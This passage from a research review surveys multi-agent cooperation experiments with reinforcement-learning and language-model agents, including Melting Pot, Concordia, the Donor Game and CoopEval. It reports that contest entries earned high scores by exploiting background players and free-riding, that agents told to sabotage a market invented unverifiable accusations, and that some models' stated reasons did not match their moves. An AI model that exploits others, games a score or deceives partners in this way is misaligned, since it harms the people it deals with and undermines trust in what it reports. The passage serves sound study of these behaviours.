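| Harvest: ten focal players and six overpickers | 15.9 | 13.4 |

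In Cleanup, the selfish agents earned nothing when they played with each other because none of them cleaned, but they earned 280.5 each when unfamiliar partners did the cleaning. Prosocial agents placed with those partners earned even more, perhaps because the selfish agents had seen too few apples during training to become good at picking them. An agent trained directly on that scenario earned 722.6.

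The prosocial agents were again vulnerable as residents. In Harvest, two overpickers among sixteen players reduced the prosocial agents' return by 63%, and with six overpickers they did worse than the selfish agents. Leibo and colleagues attribute such failures to training with only cooperators, in which the agents never learned to deal with anyone else. Weis and colleagues avoid this problem by including defectors in their training pool.

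These figures come from one training run per algorithm and game. Agapiou and colleagues later used three runs, with revised learning algorithms and more scenarios. Prosocial agents still did worse than selfish ones on average, partly because a shared reward makes it hard for an agent to learn which of its actions helped. But prosocial agents did best in Cleanup, in two versions of Harvest, and in the prisoner's dilemma and stag hunt games. The prisoner's dilemma result differs from the earlier one, which suggests that the ranking depends a good deal on the choice of unfamiliar partners and algorithms.

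The results also depend on how researchers put scores from different games on one scale. Melting Pot usually assigns 0 to the score of an agent that moves at random and 1 to the score of an "exploiter", an agent trained on the test scenario itself. In the game Coins, random play scores so badly that every trained population looked successful, although none had learned to cooperate. In the Cleanup scenario with three free-riders, the exploiters did no better than random players because they were selfish too and nobody cleaned.

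Leibo and colleagues also measured what the background players earned in the visitor scenarios. On average, these players earned more with prosocial visitors than with selfish ones. The main score does not reflect this difference.

### How teams won the Melting Pot contest

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes a public contest held in 2023 that attracted more than 600 participants. Of the 73 teams that submitted agents during development, 23 reached the final evaluation. The organisers wanted agents that achieve their goals in ways that also benefit the group, but they ranked entries only by the main score, the focal players' return.

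Teams could practise on 22 public scenarios in four games: Cleanup, the prisoner's dilemma with tokens, a berry-planting game and Territory, in which nine players claim walls and can permanently eliminate each other by shooting. The final evaluation ran 80 episodes on each of 51 held-out scenarios. Eight of the 23 teams beat the best of the organisers' earlier agents.

The winning team did not use a trained network. It wrote a separate set of rules for each game and improved them by watching how they performed. In Cleanup, its agents lined up along a wall, and at step 35 the two nearest the water became cleaners while the others went to pick apples. In the prisoner's dilemma, they picked up defect tokens whenever they could see any. (This did not pay especially well. When the organisers compared eight entries, the winner came out worst at that game.)

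In Territory, the winning team's agents began with a fixed sequence of turns and beam shots. If a neighbour did not perform the same sequence, they treated it as a stranger and tried to shoot it. At least two other highly ranked teams also programmed their agents to identify team-mates by their behaviour. One of these teams had its agents paint only the middle of each wall at the start of Territory. These signals work like a greenbeard gene, except that no impostor could learn to copy them, because the background agents were fixed before the teams invented the signals.

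Teams had good reason to want signals that identified their own agents. One team that used reinforcement learning wrote that the ideal strategy in the prisoner's dilemma was to cooperate with its own agents and defect against the background players. But it could not use the images its agents received to tell the two groups apart, so it trained its agents to cooperate with everybody, which gave a better average score than defecting against everybody.

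Trivedi and colleagues found that teams with high focal returns often left the background players with low ones, especially when the agents followed hand-written rules. In one episode of Territory, two focal agents shot the only background player and then shared the land. In an episode of Cleanup, focal agents lined up to recognise each other, started cleaning so that a reciprocating background player would join in, and then left it to clean while they ate apples. The group gets more apples this way than if nobody cleans, but the focal agents are free-riding.

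The top two teams also did very well in some games and very badly in others, but could still rank highest because scores were averaged over all four games. The organisers concluded that they should have ranked teams game by game, made the final scenarios less like the public ones and used several measures of the group's welfare. They had expected that trained agents would not exploit the distinction between focal and background players, and had not planned for hand-written rules.

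Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, reanalysed the results using the organisers' labels for what each scenario required, such as reciprocity, forgiveness or following a convention. They used a statistical model to estimate how likely each entry was to succeed with and without each requirement. The highest-scoring entries had their clearest advantage where the requirements were absent. Some lower-scoring entries did better than some of the leaders where reciprocity or following a convention was required.

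Tešić and colleagues suggest that the leading entries probably gained much of their edge in scenarios that did not reward prosocial ability. General skill at the games could produce the same pattern, and some of the requirements were tested in only a few scenarios. Because the estimates of "ability" come from the focal players' scores, an entry that tricks a reciprocator into doing all the cleaning can get credit for reciprocity.

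### The Concordia contest for language models

Organisers of the Melting Pot contest helped run a successor for language models in 2024. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai et al., 2025) reports the results. The contest used Concordia, a text-based simulator in which agents describe what they want to do and a game master decides what happens.

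The contest used five settings:

- Contestants in a reality show discuss and then play games such as the prisoner's dilemma.
- Friends choose which pub to go to, knowing that one may turn out to be closed.
- Fruit merchants haggle over prices.
- Workers decide whether to strike for higher wages or keep working for pay.
- Two villages negotiate a defence against raiders and then have to contribute to it.

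All agents ran on the same small model, Google's nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2, so that no team could win by paying for a better one. Teams submitted only the code around the model, which could give it a memory, do calculations or break a decision into steps. There were 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted agents. As in Melting Pot, the agents played both as residents and as visitors. The organisers first ranked them on held-out scenarios using Elo ratings, as in chess, and then had the best ones play each other.

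The average score was 0.426, on a scale from 0 (the lowest possible score in each scenario) to 1 (the highest). Only five agents did significantly better than a simple baseline called the rational agent, and most did about as well or worse. Before the contest, the organisers labelled each setting with the skills it required. An agent's expected score was 10 to 20 percentage points lower when a scenario required persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour.

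Persuasion was the main skill that separated the best agents from the baseline, while the weakest agents were poor at discouraging antisocial behaviour. Some agents lost track of their task, made selfish decisions or acted differently from the strategy in their code. Smith and colleagues attribute these failures partly to the model, which sometimes produced meaningless text. Several teams also reported much higher scores on the public scenarios than on the 14 held-out ones, so their code may have fitted the public scenarios too closely. The results are therefore weak evidence of what the much stronger models of late 2026 could do.

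Smith and colleagues chose scenarios so that an agent would do well only by finding opportunities for mutual gain. A high score is therefore better evidence of cooperation than it is in Melting Pot. They also included some uncooperative background players to see whether agents could adapt when no such opportunities existed.

### What a test of resistance to invasion would add

Smith and colleagues borrow another aim from evolutionary game theory, that a cooperative population should keep non-cooperative strategies from spreading. They propose testing this with resident scenarios that include uncooperative newcomers. However, the number of newcomers in such a scenario is fixed, and ranking by the residents' score can miss what matters most for invasion.

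Suppose six residents and two constant defectors each play every other player once, with the payoffs 3, 0, 4 and 1.

| Residents' behaviour | Score of each resident | Score of each newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate with everyone | 15 | 25 |
| Cooperate, but defect against the newcomers | 17 | 7 |
| Defect against everyone | 7 | 7 |

Residents score almost the same in the first two populations, and far higher than in the third. But if players leave copies in proportion to their scores, the newcomers will take over the first population and die out in the second, a difference that shows only in the last column.

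A test of invasion would therefore also record the newcomers' earnings, adjust the share of each type accordingly and repeat the game with the new mixture. Melting Pot provides most of what this requires. However, when Leibo and colleagues measured the background players' returns, they left out the resident scenarios, in which a few newcomers face an established population, because these contain too few background players for a reliable average. A test of invasion would have to run those scenarios for more episodes.

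The newcomers should also be able to learn. A population that resists a constant defector may still be exploited by one that learns the population's recognition signal or cooperates until its partners trust it. Leibo and colleagues already train exploiters against the background players to estimate the highest possible score. Training exploiters against the focal population instead could reveal its weaknesses. Piche and colleagues did something similar by training new selfish language models against frozen partners. The same method could test the shared reward networks of Wang and colleagues, whose agents never faced a partner without one.

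## Language models handing down strategies in the Donor Game

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) let populations of language models pass strategies down over ten generations without changing the models themselves. Before play, each agent writes a one-sentence strategy, and new agents in the next generation read the strategies of the agents that did best.

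### One donation

The Donor Game is a standard way to study indirect reciprocity, in which agents help those who have helped others. Twelve agents start with 10 units each. In every round, the program pairs each donor with a recipient. The donor chooses how much to give up, and the recipient gets twice that amount. Donors and recipients swap roles for the next round. Vallinder and Hughes arranged the pairings to rule out direct reciprocity, so a donor can gain from giving only if later donors learn of it and reward it.

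A donor sees what share of its resources the recipient gave away in the previous round, what share the agent that received this gift had given in the round before, and so on for up to three rounds. In the paper's example prompt, the donor has 74 units and the recipient has 56. The recipient last gave 60% to an agent that had given 50% to another, which had also given 50%. If the donor gives half of its resources, it keeps 37 units and the recipient ends up with 130, which raises their combined total from 130 to 167. In return, the donor gets only a record of having given 50%, which its next partner will see.

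Because recipients can pass on what they receive, small differences in generosity compound over the game's 12 rounds. If all agents always gave the same share, the rules imply these averages:

| Share given each time | Average resources after 12 rounds |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10 |
| 20% | 37 |
| 50% | 394 |
| 80% | 5,413 |
| 100% | 30,720 |

A tenfold gap in resources between two populations may therefore reflect a difference of only 30 percentage points in giving.

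### The selection loop

Each run goes like this:

1. Twelve agents read the rules, reason briefly and write their strategies.
2. They play the game twice, with resources reset in between. Agents that receive in the last round have an advantage, and playing twice lets each agent do so once.
3. The six agents with the highest average resources survive and keep their strategies.
4. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores, with an instruction to modify this advice into a strategy of their own. The next generation then plays.

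An agent's fitness is its individual wealth. Agents are told to finish with as many units as possible and that the top half will survive. All twelve compete in one group, so there is no selection between groups to favour cooperators. Strategies vary between agents because the model generates text partly at random.

In theory, cooperation can survive under these rules. Helping only recipients with a good record is stable against free-riders if qb > c, where q is the probability of knowing the recipient's record. This condition is Hamilton's rule with q in place of relatedness. In this game, b is twice c, and donors see the recipient's last donation in every round except the first.

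However, that strategy can't keep out agents that give to everyone. As in populations of generous tit-for-tat, such agents can grow in number and let free-riders back in. More stable norms treat refusing to help a stingy recipient as justified. To apply such a norm, a donor has to know how the recipient's earlier partner behaved, so the record goes back more than one round.

### Results for the three models

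Vallinder and Hughes ran five populations with each of three models. With Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, average resources rose over the generations. With Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, they rose weakly at best, and in a shorter version of the paper, Vallinder and Hughes (2025) describe no overall trend. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, resources fell in all five runs as agents moved towards defection, although resources started so low that the absolute change was tiny.

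The introduction to The Cognitive Revolution's interview with both researchers, *Claude Cooperates! Exploring Cultural Evolution in LLM Societies*, reports totals of 3,000 to 5,000 units for Claude and a few hundred for Gemini, with almost no growth for GPT-4o. Agents that always gave three quarters of their resources would earn about as much as the Claude populations, and agents that always gave half would earn about as much as the Gemini populations.

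Cooperation failed to develop in two of the five Claude runs, where agents gave 44% and 47% on average in the first generation, compared with 50%, 53% and 54% in the other three. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a population that starts below some threshold of generosity will end up defecting. The five runs fit this explanation but are too few to establish a threshold. Several Gemini runs improved for a while and then collapsed.

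The differences between models remained when the researchers changed the multiplier from 2 to 1.5 or 3. When donors saw only the recipient's last donation, cooperation rose less with Claude and not at all with Gemini.

### How the written strategies changed

A Claude agent in the first generation planned to give 40% of its units at first and then the average of the three donations in the record, but never less than 10% or more than 70%. A strategy from the tenth generation started at 62%. It then gave a weighted average of the three donations, with 76% of the weight on the recipient's own and 19% and 5% on the next two, plus 19 percentage points, up to a maximum of 89%. It used a less generous rule for recipients that had given less than 24%. In the exchange described above, the first strategy would give 53% of the donor's 74 units and the second would give 77%.

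The new weights may matter more than the higher starting point. The first strategy gives a recipient's own last donation a weight of one third in deciding what it receives. An agent that gives one more unit can expect 2 × 1/3 = 0.67 units back from an equally rich donor, a net loss. Under the later strategy it can expect 2 × 0.76 = 1.52 units, a net gain. (Both returns are somewhat higher if the next donor is richer, as is usual when resources are growing.) With equally rich donors, the weight must exceed one half for giving more to produce a net gain, which is the same c/b threshold as in Wolfe and Plotkin's model of reciprocity. Two other Claude strategies from the tenth generation put weights of 85% and 90% on the recipient's own donation.

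GPT-4o's strategies instead became less generous. One from the first generation started by donating 20%, while one from the tenth started at 6% and added 7 points if any donor in the record had given more than half. An agent would have to give away most of what it had to earn that small increase, so agents in such a population do better by giving little. Gemini's strategies hardly changed and contained few numbers, relying on phrases such as "a moderate donation".

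Strategies became longer with all three models, most of all with Claude, but longer strategies are not necessarily better. The Claude strategy described above also includes a rule to raise donations in the last 14% of rounds, which is never applied because agents don't know how long the game is. The strategy also lacks the norm of justified punishment, which would excuse a recipient for having been stingy towards a stingy partner. Instead, it gives the recipient less if its earlier partner was stingy. Vallinder and Hughes mention that a longer record could also help by showing how generous the population is in general, and this explanation fits the strategy better.

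### Costly punishment

In a second version of the game, a donor could also punish the recipient by spending some of its own units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. Average resources rose further with Claude, changed little with GPT-4o and fell substantially with Gemini, whose agents punished in 14.29% of encounters.

Claude agents punished in 0.06% of encounters, which is about four punishments in the five runs' 7,200 encounters at most. So few punishments can hardly explain the gain, but the threat of punishment might, since the prompt warned agents that others could punish them too. The gain could also be due to chance, because Claude's results varied so much between runs.

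### Selection or rewriting?

The main objection to the experiment is that generosity could rise without selection. If Claude tends to make advice more generous when rewriting it, donations would go up even if the program picked the survivors at random.

The simple form of Price's equation used earlier leaves this out, but the full equation has a second term for the average difference between parents and offspring. Suppose that agents in one generation give 50% on average, the six survivors give 52%, and the six new agents give 56%. The average rises by four points to 54%. If the new agents had copied the survivors exactly, it would have risen by only two, so selection and rewriting each account for half of the increase.

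Vallinder and Hughes raise this possibility and call it mutation bias. In the best Claude run, selection favoured more generous agents in six of the ten generations, compared with two in the best GPT-4o run. They describe this selection effect in Claude as quite weak. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. They say that measuring the bias properly would require comparing new agents' strategies against a fixed set of partners.

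Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues make the same objection in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) and include a control without selection in their experiment. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) also removes selection to study how language models rewrite programs. In the Donor Game, the equivalent would be to choose the six survivors at random and change nothing else.

Even with that control, new agents would see the survivors' scores and might work out which advice had worked, so a further control could hide the scores. In the interview, Vallinder says that such guided variation is normal in human culture, where people usually have some idea of what they are trying to improve. So the rise in cooperation would still be real if a bias in rewriting caused it. But the experiment would then be evidence about how Claude edits advice, and much weaker evidence that its agents' norms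 can resist free-riders.

Each population also used a single model, so Claude agents never met GPT-4o agents. The Claude strategy described above would give 29% of its resources to a recipient that had given 6%, much less than it would give a generous one. It might therefore avoid losing out to such agents, but the paper reports no mixed populations, though the interview mentions early experiments with them. The comparison between developers is also uneven. Gemini 1.5 Flash is a small model, and a run with it cost $0.09, compared with $10.21 for a run with Claude.

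### Newer models in a different game

Two studies by Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) compare newer models from different developers. One tested four Western models: OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The other, *Not a Monolith*, tested four Chinese models: DeepSeek V4 Pro, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and Zhipu's GLM-5.1. Both follow a method from *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025).

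The game is a 1,000-round prisoner's dilemma with Axelrod's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each model writes 25 strategies when told to be aggressive, 25 when told to be cooperative and 25 under a neutral instruction, and a language model turns them into code. Each of the 12 agents in a population then has one of these three attitudes and draws a random strategy of that type for every match. After all agents have played each other, the program copies one with probability proportional to its total payoff, and the copy replaces a random agent. This update, called a Moran process, repeats until only one attitude is left.

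No model rewrites anything between generations, so mutation bias can't affect the result. Without selection, each attitude would take over in a fraction of runs equal to its starting share of the population. The table shows how often aggressive agents took over in 500 runs. Each range covers four models and three ways of prompting them.

| Starting population | Without selection | Western models | Chinese models |
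|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 12 aggressive | 33% | 2–27% | 1–23% |
| 4 of 12 aggressive, 10% of moves flipped | 33% | 14–40% | 25–44% |
| 8 of 12 aggressive | 67% | 12–65% | 17–70% |
| 8 of 12 aggressive, 10% of moves flipped | 67% | 52–77% | 55–80% |

Selection worked against aggressive strategies in nearly every case when there were no errors. Errors removed much of the non-aggressive strategies' advantage, as one would expect of strategies that resemble tit-for-tat.

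Takeover rates were low partly because the aggressive strategies were often poor exploiters. With the plainest prompt, Qwen3-Max's aggressive strategies never cooperated and earned about 1 point per round against everyone, while its cooperative strategies earned 3 with each other. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 criticised and revised its own strategies, the aggressive ones scored almost as well as the cooperative ones, and aggressive takeovers in balanced populations rose from 2% to 23%.

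*Not a Monolith* found differences between Chinese developers' models. In balanced populations with the plainest prompt, aggressive agents took over in 9% of runs with DeepSeek's model and 8% with Zhipu's, but only 2% with Moonshot's and 1% with Alibaba's. These four models averaged 5%, the same as the four Western models. However, the 500 runs for each model reuse one set of 75 strategies, so they do not show how much the results would change with a new set.

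Cooperative agents won most often in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt in the Western study, and in 6 of 12 in the Chinese study. This gap means little, because cooperative and neutral strategies behave almost identically and often finished nearly tied. When Zúñiga Bolívar had another model convert a tenth of the Chinese strategies into code, the Chinese study's count rose from 6 to 9.

### Whether the studies test the same thing

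The newer studies test whether cooperative strategies beat aggressive ones when a model wrote both in advance. Partners in those studies meet for 1,000 rounds and can reciprocate directly. In the Donor Game, cooperation depends on reputation, and a model has to improve on inherited advice without being told to be cooperative or aggressive.

Two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, performed very differently in the Donor Game but similarly in the prisoner's dilemma experiment by Willis and colleagues. With the plainest prompt and balanced populations, aggressive agents took over in 14% of runs with GPT-4o and 4% with Claude, both well below 33%. Zúñiga Bolívar notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative of the four Western models, although GPT-4o had come last in the Donor Game, and suggests that the model's generation matters. The change of game could explain the reversal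 just as well.

Model generations may differ too. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that cooperation varies by developer and generation. The 2024 ranking is therefore a poor guide to current models, and repeating the Donor Game with them would be more informative than comparing results across games.

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, mixed different models in one population. The models played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against each other and against classic strategies such as tit-for-tat, and higher-scoring agents multiplied. OpenAI's models cooperated consistently, while Google's exploited cooperators and in one tournament eliminated OpenAI's. Each tournament ran only once.

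Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated 512 users who each chose a model and told it to be either selfish or public-spirited. Users tended to copy the choices of others who earned more. In three games played in groups of 64, selfish instructions came to dominate, and total earnings fell to between 4% and 23% on a scale where 0% is the worst possible result and 100% is the best. In groups of four, total earnings were between 57% and 91% on the same scale.

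Selfish strategies written by GPT-5.4 Mini made up most of the population in two of the three large-group games, although the model had looked the most cooperative in the prisoner's dilemma. Players in the large-group games saw only how many others had cooperated in the previous round, so they could not single out a free-rider the way a donor in the Donor Game can.

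## Selection among language models with contracts, mediators and reputation

Selection on individual payoff favours whatever the game rewards, so an experimenter can change the rules of the game instead of the score. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added repeated play, reputation, mediators or contracts to four social dilemmas played by six language models. For every mechanism except reputation, they worked out which models would spread.

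### Four games and six models

- In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. A lone defector gets 3 and its partner 0.
- In the public goods game, each of three players keeps or contributes one point. The program multiplies the contributions by 1.5 and divides them equally, so a contributor gets back only half of what it puts in.
- In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, both players get that amount. Otherwise both get the lower number, plus 2 for the player who named it and minus 2 for the other. Naming one less than the partner always pays, which drives both players down to 2.
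- In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides whether to share the returns. Each gets 10 if both cooperate and 4 if neither does. If the first invests and the second keeps everything, the second gets 20 and the first gets nothing.

The six entrants were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, the older GPT-4o, the small open model Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash twice, once with reasoning and once without. Each model received an instruction to maximise its own points, and the prompts did not include the names of the games.

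In the plain games, the five newer entrants defected almost every time, whether or not they used reasoning. Only GPT-4o cooperated often, about half the time in three of the games and about a fifth of the time in the public goods game.

### What each arrangement changes

Under repetition, the same players have an 80% chance of meeting again after each round, and they see what happened in the last three rounds. A player who defects in the prisoner's dilemma gains 1 point once. If the partner then defects for three rounds, the player's expected loss is 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 = 1.95 points, so a selfish player should cooperate with a partner that retaliates.

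Under the reputation mechanism, players change partners every round and see a record of each new partner's recent games. A longer version of the record also includes games played by that partner's earlier partners.

A mediator is a published rule that chooses a move for the players who delegate to it, depending on how many do. Suppose it cooperates if both players delegate and defects if only one does. A player whose partner delegates gets 2 by delegating too, but at most 1 by playing for itself. If the partner does not delegate, the mediator defects, which is the player's best move anyway. Delegating is therefore never worse than playing for oneself. A mediator that cooperated for a single delegator would leave that player open to exploitation.

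A contract attaches a payment to each move and takes effect only if every player signs. Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma, anyone who defects must pay the other player 2 points. The row player's payoffs become:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2 | 0 + 2 = 2 |
| **Defect** | 3 − 2 = 1 | 1 − 2 + 2 = 1 |

Cooperating now earns 1 point more whatever the other player does. A selfish player should also sign, because without the contract both players defect and get 1, while with it both cooperate and get 2. A player cannot refuse to sign while the partner remains bound. Nobody pays when both cooperate, and any payment above 1 would also make cooperating the better choice.

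The models designed the mediators and contracts themselves. Each model proposed one, all of them voted, and the program picked one of the proposals with the most approvals. Most proposals were good enough to work. In the prisoner's dilemma, 81% of the proposed contracts made cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the other player did.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that each kind of arrangement can make cooperation stable among selfish players, provided repeated games are likely enough to continue. But a population in which everyone defects and refuses every contract is also stable, so the proof does not show which outcome the models will reach.

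### Selection on a table of payoffs

Every combination of models played each game three times, except under reputation, where partners changed. Tewolde and colleagues put the average payoffs into a version of the replicator equation. Each model started with a sixth of the population. At each of 1,000 steps, the program multiplied a model's share by e^(0.1 × payoff) and rescaled the shares to add up to 1. If one model earns one point more than another, the ratio of its share to the other's therefore grows by about 10.5% per step.

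The calculation corresponds to users gradually switching to whichever model earns more. Nobody retrained the models and, unlike in the Donor Game, no text passed between generations. The table shows average payoffs on a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

| Arrangement | Before selection | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
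| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Reputation, short record | 0.321 | Not calculated |
| Reputation, long record | 0.227 | Not calculated |
| Mediators | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

(With partners changing every round, a payoff under reputation does not belong to any one pairing, so there is no table to put into the equation.)

In the plain games, selection drove out GPT-4o, the one model that often cooperated. It earned 0.72 points on average in the prisoner's dilemma, while the others earned between 1.06 and 1.28.

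Selection also worked against GPT-4o when mediators were available, but for the opposite reason. It often failed to delegate and averaged 1.31 points in the prisoner's dilemma, compared with 2.08 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In some cases it correctly identified delegating as the best choice in its written reasoning, but still picked an action at random to "stay unpredictable". Before selection, mediators had done worse than contracts mainly because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B delegated unreliably, and the difference disappeared once these models had lost most of their share of the population.

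Contracts did not rule out exploitation in the mixed population. In the public goods game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have received if everyone had defected. Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 that full cooperation pays. Both figures varied widely between runs. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

Qwen led at first, but against the population that remained after selection it earned 1.47, slightly less than the average. Axelrod had expected a similar decline for his exploiters if the strategies they exploited could become rarer.

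The figures after selection give little evidence of how new exploiters would fare. The replicator equation only changes the shares of the six entrants, so it cannot produce a model trained to find loopholes in contracts. Tewolde and colleagues leave such agents to later work. Part of the increase also comes from removing models that played badly, and a population of capable models might have cooperated about as well from the start.

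### Why changing partners weakened cooperation

Repetition and reputation both rely on players responding to past behaviour, but the models did much worse when their partners changed. These figures are average payoffs before selection, rescaled so that universal defection is 0% and universal cooperation is 100%.

| Game | Same partners | Changing partners, short record |
|---|---|---|
| Trust game | 89% | 67% |
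| Prisoner's dilemma | 77% | 41% |
| Public goods game | 33% | 17% |
| Traveller's dilemma | 36% | 4% |

Under reputation, players gained surprisingly little from a record of cooperating. The models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record yet. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners that had just defected.

The effect of the continuation probability also contradicts the theory. When Tewolde and colleagues raised it from 70% to 80% and then 90%, average payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma with the short record fell from 1.54 to 1.41 and then 1.32, even though a good reputation should have become more valuable.

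The models did worse here with the long record than with the short one, even though the long record allows for norms of justified punishment and a longer record had helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the Donor Game. Tewolde suggests in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that the models may have struggled because they had no way to agree on a norm for interpreting the records. He also stresses that the comparison covers particular versions of each arrangement, so a better reputation system might change the ranking.

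### Enforcement, trust and accurate records

In *CoopEval*, a program enforces every contract, follows the mediator's published rule exactly and supplies accurate histories. Two other experiments give some idea of how much these guarantees matter, though neither includes selection.

Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, simulated a market of 18 traders, all running on DeepSeek-V3. Each trader could produce one good but needed two others, and it could take a partner's goods without delivering its own. The researchers added programmed defectors in three waves, until they made up 16 of the 34 agents. With no special arrangement, the original traders earned an average of 1,209 points each over 200 rounds. They could already remember how past partners had behaved, so this baseline includes a form of repetition.

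Mediators raised the total to 1,556, but it fell below the baseline with contracts (1,130) and with public reputation scores (1,105). These contracts did not guarantee delivery, because a trader could break one by paying a 6-point penalty. Traders broke 21% of the contracts that came due, and no penalty could have deterred the programmed defectors. Proposing, reviewing and signing a contract also took several steps, and traders completed only 2,717 trades with contracts, compared with 12,563 without. The mediator charged no fee and took one step to use.

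Each condition had a single run, so the smaller gaps may be chance. When Ng and Shen replaced the programmed defectors with language models told to sabotage the market, the first version of the prompt raised the total with mediators to 1,773. The most effective version lowered it to 1,350. Saboteurs given that version cited real trades and added accusations about other traders' motives that nobody could check. Traders can still lose trust in honest partners when a mediator guarantees delivery.

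The wording of a contract can matter as much as its enforcement. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026), pairs of identical models crossed a board of coloured squares, paying a chip of the matching colour for each step. Each player had plenty of chips in one colour and needed its partner to pay for steps in the other. Without a contract, either player could promise to pay and then not do it.

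Contracts written as code, which the program carried out automatically, raised the players' joint score from 77% to 89% of the maximum. On boards where both players needed help, both finished in 61% of games without a contract and 79% with a coded one, but only 46% with a contract in ordinary language. A separate model interpreted these informal contracts accurately, but neither kind of contract usually covered enough squares. Players with informal contracts proposed fewer than half as many further deals, often because they believed the contract already covered what they needed.

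Even perfect enforcement protects only the players who take part. Tewolde and colleagues warn that the same arrangements could help agents collude at the expense of others. Contracts also require rewards that players can transfer to each other, and outside a game rewards often can't be transferred.

### Cooperation that ignores the stakes

Models may cooperate at high rates without responding to their incentives. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested five models, each from a different developer, in a game based on climate change. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 units to a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120, players keep whatever they have left. If it falls short, all of them lose their savings with probability p.

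An equal share of the target is 20 units. If everyone contributes that much, everyone keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each player keeps 40(1 − p) on average, where p is the risk. That is 36 at a risk of 10% and 4 at a risk of 90%. Reaching the target therefore leaves the group better off only when the risk is above 50%.

In games among six copies of the same model, four of the five models contributed about 20 units at every risk above zero. Four also contributed at zero risk, when contributing could not help anyone. In an earlier experiment with people under the same rules, half of the groups succeeded at a risk of 90% and none did at 10%.

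The prompt explains part of the contrast with *CoopEval*, where models told to maximise their own points almost always defected in the plain games. In their main prompt, Huynh and colleagues told players that the group "must" reach the target and gave them no goal of their own. When a more neutral prompt added that only the player's own payoff mattered, average contributions at zero risk fell from 18 units to 0.3 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 19.9 to 1.4 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. But both still contributed about 20 units at a risk of 10%. Only GPT-5.6 Luna responded strongly to the size of the risk, contributing 8 units at 10% and 20 at 90%.

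Three of the models mostly answered correctly when asked separately which strategy had the higher payoff, but this barely affected how they played. So although models in *CoopEval* often cited the payoff as their reason for cooperating, their stated reasons are weak evidence of what determined their moves.

### Small populations and large ones

Huynh and colleagues also calculated which model would spread if agents copied those that earned more, using payoffs from games with two models at the same table. The result depended on population size. In a population of six, which fills a single table, selection favoured Qwen3-235B. At a risk of 90%, the selected populations reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% for models picked at random. In a population of 30 with randomly mixed tables, selection favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at risks of 50% and 90%.

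Qwen usually contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last, while Gemini contributed 2 in all ten. If one Qwen agent plays this way with five Gemini agents, the pool ends at 118 and misses the target. At a risk of 90%, Qwen then keeps 2.2 units on average, slightly more than the 2 kept by each Gemini agent in its group. In a larger population, Gemini agents in groups that reach the target keep 20 each, far more than Qwen. Extortion does well in very small populations of prisoner's dilemma players for the same reason, because the extortioner earns more than its opponents.

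Large populations do not always select the better model. At a risk of 10%, Qwen won at both population sizes. Weakening selection or removing one of the models changed the winners.

The replicator equation in *CoopEval* describes a very large population, so its results may not hold for a handful of agents. Repetition looks like the most vulnerable mechanism, because a player that defects first earns more than its partner. With the mediator described earlier, a player that refuses to delegate and defects gets 1, the same as its partner. The example contract would favour cooperation even in a population of two, because a lone defector gets 1 and its partner gets 2.

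## Programs written by language models and improved on a group score

A language model can also write a program that plays the game. In *Cooperation and Exploitation in LLM Policy Synthesis for Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Gallego, 2026), a model wrote one program for all ten agents in Gathering or Cleanup, then revised it several times based on the group's average reward. The agents are in effect clones judged by a group score, and the Lausanne robots foraged best under the same combination.

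All ten agents run the same program, but they can behave differently because the program can assign jobs by agent number. Some agents can therefore benefit from others' cleaning without doing any themselves. As with Wang and colleagues' shared reward networks, though, free-riding within the group gives no version of the program an advantage over another.

### Writing, checking, playing and revising

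The loop has four steps:

1. The model reads a description of the game, a list of ready-made functions (one finds the shortest path to the nearest apple) and a sample program that only picks apples. It then writes a program that chooses an agent's action at each step from the complete state of the game.
2. Software checks the code for forbidden operations and runs it for 50 steps. If the code fails, the model gets the error message and tries again, for up to three attempts.
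3. Ten copies of the program play 1,000-step games from five random starting points.
4. The model receives its program and the results, and writes an improved version.

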